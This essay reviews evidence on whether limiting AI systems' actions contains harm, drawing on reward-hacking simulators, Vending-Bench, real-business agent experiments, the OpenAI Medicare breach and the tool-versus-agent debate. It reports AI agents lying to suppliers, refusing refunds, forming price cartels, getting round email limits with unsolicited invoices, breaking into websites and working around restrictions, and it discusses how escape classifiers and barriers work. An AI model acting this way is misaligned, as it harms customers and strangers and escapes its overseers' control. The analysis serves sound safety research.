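In the COVID simulator, the program had the same three actions whatever the size of its network. Each day it could tighten, loosen or keep the current social distancing rules, which had five levels. The proxy counted public health and the economy, and the true reward also counted political cost. Above a certain network size, the program's behavior changed abruptly, and it imposed rules early, before there was much sign of an outbreak in hospitals. The proxy rose and the true reward dropped sharply.

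This is good evidence for the rival explanation of weak capability, because a more capable program scored lower on the true reward with the same three actions. It is more debatable whether the program did harm, since the larger networks kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, and somebody who gives little weight to political cost would prefer their policy.

The same difficulty arises in a third simulator, where the program gives insulin to a patient with diabetes and the true reward is the patient's expected bill. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assume that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs 32 cents, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used more than that for each visit they prevented, which raised the patient's expected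 bill.

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those the change was sudden. A good record at one level of capability may therefore be a poor guide to behavior at the next, even if the available actions stay the same. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors for programs that had gone wrong, but each scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

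*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the result can be with only two actions. Its example is abstract but can be pictured as packing for holidays. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a day of holiday 20. After each holiday, the next chance to pack comes about 50 days later. On a packing day, the program can either move on to the holiday or keep packing.

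Suppose the designers notice that people choose to pack and conclude that packing is worth 1. Going on holiday whenever possible then scores (1 + 20) / 52, or about 0.4 a day, while packing forever scores 1 a day, so the program packs forever. The true value of doing so is −1 a day, the lowest of any policy, whereas going on holiday whenever possible would have yielded about 0.37.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mistake of this kind suffices if the goal is valuable and rare enough. With only two actions, the loss can't exceed 1 a day, but a maximizer can still reach that limit.

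### Programs that write what they promote

A recommender can promote a false post only if somebody has written one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied language models that write the content themselves and learn from what an audience prefers.

El and Zou used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, each picked the one they liked better. They then trained the model to write more like the winners. In the variant called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

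The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests against its untrained version. The last two columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or as disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
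| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Both figures are for Qwen on social media, where the rise amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its elections figures combine different models as well.

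Some of the invented details were minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

The evaluation used 1,024 items per task. If each item got one text, Qwen's flagged sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its flagged social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, too large a change to be easily explained by chance. Flagged content rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. Both exceptions were Llama on social media, where the model gained readers while becoming more accurate, so higher engagement doesn't always come with more falsehood.

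In the one case El and Zou checked with people, participants also preferred the trained text, choosing it in 520 of 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches (56%). This supports the simulated gain in sales but not the gains in votes or engagement.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of wider actions, because the models could write anything both before and after training. Training changed how strongly they optimized for the metric. El and Zou had no comparison group that could only choose among pitches written by people. Their results show that a system that can write freely and is trained on the kind of metric a recommender uses will sometimes invent facts. They don't show how much less harm a system that could only rank would have done after the same training.

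### Agents with a vending machine

Trading and bidding programs already pursue profit, each with one kind of action. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives language models a similar target and many more ways to reach it. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices, moves stock and answers customers who want refunds. It is told to maximize its bank balance, which is its only score.

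In the first version of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had runs that failed, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or going into long "meltdown" loops. Later models are much better at staying on task. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the average final balance for xAI's models rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

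In the same post's description of how the newest agents behaved, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
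| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |

Some of the lies were calculated. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35, and the competitor matched the false price.

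Customers also fared badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six games. Refunds lower the bank balance, and the score doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

Every model in the table had the same metric and tools, but their conduct ranged from telling no lies to repeatedly forming cartels. The permitted actions made the misconduct possible, and how a model had been built determined whether it happened. The metric didn't require dishonesty, since the most profitable model was also the honest one.

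Honesty may still cost some models money. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions and earned less. The balances for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 come from solo runs, which have no rivals to collude with, so the cartels that Opus 5.5 turned down don't explain the gap between the two models.

Vending-Bench Arena, the version with rivals, comes closer to testing a wider range of actions. The score and the kind of shop stay the same, but several machines stand at one location, and their agents can email and trade with each other, which allows strategies that a solo agent doesn't have. Opus 5 proposed splitting up products and setting minimum prices, and it broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make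 a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control his prices. But adding rivals changes the market as well as the list of actions, and an agent facing a price war has more reason to want a truce.

Unlike the simulated traders of Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who left no evidence of an agreement, the agents in the vending cartels wrote their proposals down. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could break US competition law before it moved towards doing so. A wider range of actions gave the agents more ways to collude, but also left a record that an investigator could read.

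### Real shops and real strangers

In Vending-Bench the suppliers and customers are simulated, so no person loses anything. Project Vend, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs, put AI agents in charge of a real shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money through mistakes and exploitable discounts. Business improved in the second phase, after the team introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles. Because the team made these changes together, the project can't show what the extra tools did on their own.

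Such shops have mostly harmed their owners. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked one AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock. It also points to a visit to a full-sized AI-run store that had no customers and was losing money quickly. Nobody can talk a bidding program into a discount, because it doesn't converse. Letting a system talk gives it more actions, but it also gives other people more ways to influence it.

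An experiment with far fewer restrictions did reach strangers. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents a computer, a bank account with $300, an email address and a way to charge customers. It told them to make as much money as they could and gave them 72 hours.

The agents earned nothing from customers. They sent 2,797 emails and $12,431 of invoices that nobody had asked for. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent $12,350 of the invoices. It had offered to check people's software for faults and emailed free reports to potential customers, but ran into its email provider's sending limits. It bought a second email service, which soon blocked it as well. It then switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails each invoice to the recipient, and sent 50 of them for between $49 and $599 each.

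An agent running on Grok 4.5 found the same way around its email limit. It had been writing to job seekers who had posted their addresses on a public forum, and one of them complained of getting about three messages a day.

The email limits failed because they restricted only one way of sending strangers unwanted messages. The agent could still reach strangers' inboxes with invoices, which also demanded money. A limit on how many strangers the agent could contact by any route would also have restricted the invoices.

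The financial damage stayed small. The agents spent about $360 from their accounts and another $2,800 on running the models. But this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a wide action space, just as the feeds don't isolate the effect of a narrow one. Bottleneck Labs moderated the agents by stopping them after people complained and by cancelling every invoice. The $300 balances and the email blocks were outside limits on what the agents could do. The agents were also poor at business, and most of them were asleep more than half the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

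In December Andon Labs published a similar experiment with stricter rules, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three newer models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules, which included easy refunds and no unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total.

The misconduct Faisal describes is much milder. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, spent little and came first with an average loss of $89. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that the largest single loss was $503, for a Claude business selling funeral programs.

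Either the ban on cold outreach or the newer models could explain why the agents behaved better than in the earlier experiment. The agents in both experiments pursued profit with real money and similar tools, and the worst behavior in the earlier one was sending spam and unwanted invoices. But a model that won't invent a birth date might not have invoiced strangers even without the ban. Running the December models once with the ban and once without it would show whether the ban made a difference, though it would also annoy some strangers.

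### Persuasion by conversation

A feed can influence opinion only through the posts it selects, whereas a chatbot can ask what someone believes, answer their actual objection, and try again. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Canvassers also persuade through conversation, so this is closer to a comparison of skill than of action spaces. It does show that an agent limited to conversation can get people to donate money.

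*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler kind of influence on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without saying it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

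The chatbot produced text in both cases, so the kind of action can't explain the difference between 1 and 21. Attention probably explains part of it, because the open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the chatbot could make its covert arguments only when the subject came up. Secrecy may also have prevented the chatbot from using a persuader's most effective tactics, such as pressing a point after the user has tried to drop it. Eight weeks of contact provide very little interaction bandwidth if hardly any of that contact concerns the opinion in question.

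The figure of 21 is much larger than the shifts of about 5 points from X's ranked feed and about 2 points from moving hostile posts up or down. For several reasons, though, the ratio of 21 to 5 doesn't measure the advantage of conversation over ranking.

The points in the two results measure different things. The X result is a change in the percentage of people who give a certain answer, while the result on hostile posts is a movement along a 100-point scale. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If everyone moves down by 2 points, support could fall by 20 percentage points or not at all, depending on how many people started at 51 or 52.

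The systems also had different aims. The chatbot argued for one side of a chosen issue, and the researchers measured movement towards that side. X's program was designed to increase engagement, and any change in opinion was a by-product. If it pushed some users one way and some the other, the average would understate its influence. It would be fairer to compare the open conversation with a feed designed to change minds about the same policy.

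Finally, everyone in the feed experiments kept reading posts, many of them political, so the experiments measured the effect of one ordering compared with another, not the effect of reading a feed at all. An open argument about one policy differs much more from what a person would otherwise have encountered than a reordered feed does.

### What a clean test would hold constant

A clean test would vary the permitted actions and keep at least these things the same:

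- the metric, and how far ahead the system looks when maximizing it
- the model, so that neither group has a more capable or more honest one
- what the system can observe about its audience
- the audience, with people assigned to each version at random
- moderation and outside limits, including the rule for stopping a run

The cheapest experiment of this kind would add one group to El and Zou's. One copy of a model would choose among posts that people had written, while another could choose from the same posts or write its own. Both would maximize the number of readers who prefer their output, and checkers would count the falsehoods each one spread.

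A system with more actions has more to learn, so after the same amount of practice it may be further from its best score than a system with fewer actions. The traffic programs with finer control may have had this problem, since their proxy didn't improve. It would be safer to compare the two copies twice, once after equal practice and once when more practice no longer raises either score.

Researchers would also need roughly 11,000 texts from each copy, about ten times as many as El and Zou evaluated, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misleading pitches from 0.9% to 1.3%, the size of Qwen's change.

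To test the rival explanations, an experiment has to vary something else along with the range of actions. The table shows invented levels of harm for four systems, depending on what had been limiting the harm.

| What limited the harm | Ranks, short horizon | Ranks, long horizon | Writes too, short horizon | Writes too, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow actions | 2 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Short horizon | 2 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
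| Either one is enough | 2 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

The first column is the same in every row, and ordinary feeds provide data only for that column. Researchers who widened the actions of a short-horizon system and stopped there would find a harm of 3 in both the second and third rows. They would conclude that wide actions are fairly safe and miss the harm of 30. The same comparison could be run on small and large models, with capability in place of horizon.

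Even the full design measures only the harm that a maximizer happens to do. To estimate worst-case harm, researchers would have to give another copy the same actions and train it to do as much damage as it could. They could do that only with simulated readers, so the estimate would depend on how accurately the simulation predicts people's responses.

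## Whether general agents can be kept to narrow actions

Applied to general agents, the containment reading needs three premises:

1. Restricting what metric maximizers could do limited their harm in the past.
2. Engineers can restrict general agents in the same way.
3. People will choose to do so, even when a less restricted agent would be more useful.

The record only partly supports the first premise. The support is strongest for hard limits on totals, such as an advertiser's budget, and weakest for feeds, where short planning horizons and moderation could explain the same outcome. Even if the record fully supported the first premise, it wouldn't settle the other two, which are about a different kind of system and what people will want from it.

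### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the most developed case that very capable AI can stay restricted. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each performing a task with limited resources in limited time. Together these services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and progress in AI wouldn't depend on them.

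Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A translation program might outperform every human translator and know a great deal about the world, which helps it choose the right word, but its output is still a translation. He argues that people can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge, and that restricting the resources and information that cross a system's boundary limits what it can do even if nobody understands its inner workings.

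Drexler also argues that general agents offer "no compelling value" over a collection of services, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But he thinks services could still help bad actors, be addictive, or make dangerous agents easier to build. He also says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behavior from emerging among services need further study.

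Combining services makes containment much harder. Suppose one service finds email addresses, another writes messages and a third sends them. Each is bounded, but a program that calls all three can send a false warning to everyone in a city. The limit therefore has to apply to the combination, which the builders of the separate services may not know about.

Grace gives a different reason to expect that people can limit AI systems. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the second person's power comes from access to what society has built. An AI system's power would likewise depend on its "affordances", the opportunities to act that people give it, such as a bank account, a job or the legal right to sign a contract. People may choose not to give it many, and even a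 very clever program would be at a disadvantage without them.

Her argument applies to opportunities that somebody has to grant. It is less reassuring about computer systems with security flaws, where an agent may gain access that nobody gave it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect restrictions to last because institutions change slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and say that the invention of AI methods, the development of applications and adoption each move at their own pace. They argue that adoption in safety-critical areas lags decades behind what the technology can do. A hospital might then let a program suggest doses for years before letting it give any, and would have time to learn from mistakes.

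This delay requires an institution that stands between the agent and the action. A hospital has committees, insurers and regulators, but someone connecting an agent to their own email or brokerage account may need only a password.

### Two companies' agents on real websites

Incidents in 2026 tested whether engineers can keep general agents to permitted actions.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

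Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

The known harm was small. OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way to regain access. That assurance comes from the company whose agent was at fault, but no one has reported greater harm.

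Detection was slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It e-mailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon. That is quicker than the years Facebook's staff took to correct the weights on comments and reactions, but a general agent can do more in 83 days.

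Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude, during tests and internal use, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, gained unintended access to a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

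Researching medical spending is a narrow task, but the OpenAI agent could take a wide range of actions to do it. Drexler's proposal needs both a bounded assignment, which defines when an agent should stop, and a bounded action space, which limits what it can do before then.

With the older systems, it was easy to treat permission and ability as the same thing, because a check blocked every bid above the maximum. These agents could do things that nobody had permitted. Worst-case harm depends only on what a system can do, since an instruction it can disobey leaves the harmful action available.

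If an agent runs often enough, even near-perfect obedience is a poor substitute for a block that makes the forbidden action impossible. An agent that breaks a rule once in every 100 million runs will break it about 30 times over 3 billion runs. With a block, the expected number is zero for as long as the block works.

### Cutting off the internet

Both companies have since removed one action, live internet access, from models in testing or training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September, after a research model gained limited internet access in a separate incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs with no live internet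 access.

This is decent support for restriction as a remedy. The two companies know these models better than anyone else, and when instructions failed, they cut off the models' internet access. An agent that practices on stored copies of websites can't submit a form to a real one.

The same decisions show that the earlier restrictions were inadequate. Anthropic had already tightened its controls in August, after incidents in which internet access was open by mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent test records found no case in which a model broke through the company's standard barrier to reach outside resources. The search did find cases in which models made use of barriers that people had set up wrongly, but none of these compromised an outside system.

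So the barriers failed where people had made mistakes, much as Knight Capital's router failed on the one server that a technician had missed. If companies can learn to set up barriers correctly, they could prevent such failures, but future models may find flaws in barriers that hold today.

One of the August measures is a classifier, a program that checks each action as the agent attempts it. If the action looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. This should make incidents rarer. Unlike cutting the connection, though, it can't prevent what the software fails to recognize, a weakness it shares with Facebook's ban on recommending political groups.

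Both internet restrictions apply to training or testing. They make the companies' experiments somewhat less realistic, but neither company has to sell an agent that can't use the web. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence about what companies will do when a restriction makes the product worse.

### Why tools become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the main argument against expecting people to keep AI restricted. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished tools from agents by their last step. Both work out which action would do best on some measure, but a tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent takes the action itself. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

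Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. If a person's approval takes up a share s of the total time, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most

1 / s

times as fast. When approval takes half the time, a better program can at most double the speed. A trading firm that keeps a person in the loop therefore loses to one that doesn't, and Gwern finds it unsurprising that nobody at Knight could step in before the losses mounted.

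People also check a tool's output less as they come to trust it. Google Maps doesn't steer the car, but drivers follow its directions without thinking, and Gwern points out that enough of them doing so can change traffic across a city.

Another part of the argument is close to a proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so it can do anything a tool can do. Let V(A) be the most value that any policy using only the actions in A could produce. If B contains every action in A and some others, then

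V(B) ≥ V(A) and H(B) ≥ H(A)

The second inequality is the earlier result about worst-case harm, and the first holds for the same reason.

However, V is the value of the best available policy, and the system may follow a worse one. In the video app example, adding the false alert left the best policy as good as before but made the program behave worse. Buyers who can't predict how an agent will use extra actions therefore have a reason to prefer an agent with fewer.

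Grace similarly argues that if people can't verify what an AI system values, using it is risky, even if it would have behaved well. She also thinks agents should be compared with people who have equally good tools. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head has an advantage while shopping for groceries, but anyone choosing a mortgage can take a minute to find a calculator. On this view, agents will take over quick, unimportant tasks, and people with tools will keep many of the large decisions.

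That would protect against a single disastrous decision better than against many small ones. Each of Knight's trades was a quick, unimportant task.

The trading industry also supports Gwern's argument less well than it first appears to. Trading firms stopped requiring human approval so that they could trade faster, but they left their programs able to do little except place, change and cancel orders. Trading faster didn't require letting the programs send email. A system can run without supervision and still have very few actions, so an argument for less supervision isn't automatically an argument for a wider action space.

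Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. A program that picks its own experiments learns faster than one that has to use whatever data it receives. This is plausible, but many of these choices have little effect outside a laboratory. For example, a program that chooses which stored images to study next has more actions than one that takes them in order, but it can affect hardly anything more in the outside world.

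The commercial pressure doesn't depend on that argument. In the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that the laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being made an agent. If someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal, and the AI is the most capable resource they have, the best plan may be to let it act. The owner would still have to agree, but the advice might well be correct.

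Gwern accepts that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Many companies now sell agents, which is hard to reconcile with Drexler's claim that they offer no compelling value. He may still be right in his narrower claim that companies have little reason to give up strategic decisions.

### Advertising software that writes the ads

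The older systems are also gaining actions. Google's AI Max, introduced in 2025 for search campaigns, can write headlines and descriptions based on an advertiser's website, while Google's bidding software sets the bids. Meta offers tools that generate text and images for ads. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to let advertisers automate the whole process by the end of 2026, with the advertiser supplying a product image and a budget.

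A spending cap limits the dollars spent on ads, not the harm each dollar does to other people. When the software only set bids, the advertiser chose the ad and so largely determined the harm per dollar. Software that writes the ad can raise the harm per dollar, so the same cap can allow more harm.

Suppose a shop sells a cream that relieves dry skin, and the software finds that "cures eczema" gets twice as many clicks. A shop owner writing the ad would probably know that the claim was false. Nothing in a program that maximizes clicks or sales rules the claim out, unless someone has added a check. Using it changes neither the budget nor the range of bids. El and Zou's trained models occasionally invented details of this kind, despite instructions to stay truthful.

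### Agents that trade and pay

AI agents have begun to trade shares and cryptocurrencies for retail investors, and in June 2026 a group of US House Democrats asked the SEC to clarify how it will regulate them. OECD's *US Lawmakers Demand SEC Oversight of AI Trading Agents* classifies the matter as a hazard because the lawmakers warned of possible harm and no one had reported actual harm.

Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She described a similar shift in payments. Shoppers have so far used AI agents mainly in "recommendation mode" and made the purchases themselves, but technology firms, payment companies and shops are now working to automate the purchase too. This is almost exactly the change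 from tool to agent that Gwern describes.

Breeden doubts that approving individual actions can be the safeguard, calling it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person check everything agents do. She also said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. A rough calculation supports her doubt about checking. If a million customers each have an agent that makes 20 small decisions a day, and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the checking takes about 56,000 hours a day.

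Customers could instead give permission in advance. Someone who asks an agent to keep the fridge full might allow it to spend up to $150 a week at two named shops. The payment company can enforce both conditions without understanding the agent, so the limit resembles an advertiser's budget. Breeden points to remaining problems, including how people can securely authorize many transactions at once and who pays when one is wrong or fraudulent.

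Limits on individual agents don't address what happens when many of them act together. Breeden warns that agents could amplify market swings if they respond in similar ways to the same events. Suppose 200,000 investors use agents built on the same model, and each agent can sell at most $5,000 of shares a day. If one piece of news leads them all to sell shares in the same company, they could try to sell $1 billion of those shares in one day without any agent exceeding its limit.

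She therefore raises the possibility of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Exchanges already pause trading after sharp price moves. A market-wide halt would also avoid one problem of the 2010 flash crash, when firms withdrew at different moments.

But a trading halt begins after prices have moved, and it works because an exchange can stop every order in one place. There is no single place to stop agents that send email or use other people's websites.

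Breeden also mentions building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. That would change the metric but not the action space, so it would protect the market only as well as designers specified the objectives. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find which features of agents lead them to herd.

### An email assistant that can only draft

An email assistant shows how much a restriction reduces usefulness. A hypothetical user answers 60 emails a day and spends 3 minutes on each, or 180 minutes in total. Reading and sending a good draft takes her only 45 seconds. The table shows what she gains from each wider set of permissions, assuming she reads every email the assistant isn't allowed to send by itself.

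| What the assistant can do | Minutes saved a day | Most emails it can send unread in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Write drafts | 135 | 0 |
| Also send up to 20 replies a day to listed colleagues | 150 | 20, to colleagues |
| Send up to 100 emails a day to anyone | 180 | 100, to anyone |
| Send any number of emails to anyone | 180 | No limit |

An assistant that can only draft emails provides three-quarters of the possible time saving. Letting it answer colleagues saves another 15 minutes and affects only people who can walk over and ask what a message meant. Removing the cap of 100 emails saves no time, because the user never needs that many, but it allows the assistant to send a million. Some restrictions take away almost nothing useful, and a designer who wants to limit harm should use those before asking anyone to give up something useful.

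The balance is different for a company that answers 10,000 customers a day. At 45 seconds a draft, checking takes 125 hours, or about 16 people working eight-hour days. Managers will be tempted to cut the time. At 5 seconds a draft, two people could do the work, but they would only have time to press "send".

If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, an assistant that writes 10,000 drafts a day produces ten with serious mistakes. Careful checkers who catch 90% of these let one through, while hurried checkers who catch 20% let eight through, which is close to having no check. The formal restriction is the same in both cases, because the assistant still can't send anything by itself.

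The assistant's metric can also weaken the check. If its developer scores it by the share of drafts that users send unchanged, it can raise its score by leaving out details that might make a user stop and think, such as the fee in a contract she is about to accept. Drexler argues that advice need not work this way. A developer could score each draft by the predicted result if the user sends it, so the assistant would gain nothing by persuading her to send it. But he concedes that competition may still favor systems with perversely appealing messages. A company choosing between two assistants may well prefer the one whose drafts its staff accept more often.

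The number of emails is also a poor measure of the damage they can do. A single reply that passes every cap in the table can accept a contract or tell a customer to pay into the wrong bank account. The best protection against a misdirected payment may lie outside the assistant, with customers who phone to confirm any change of bank details. That check works whether a person or a program wrote the email.
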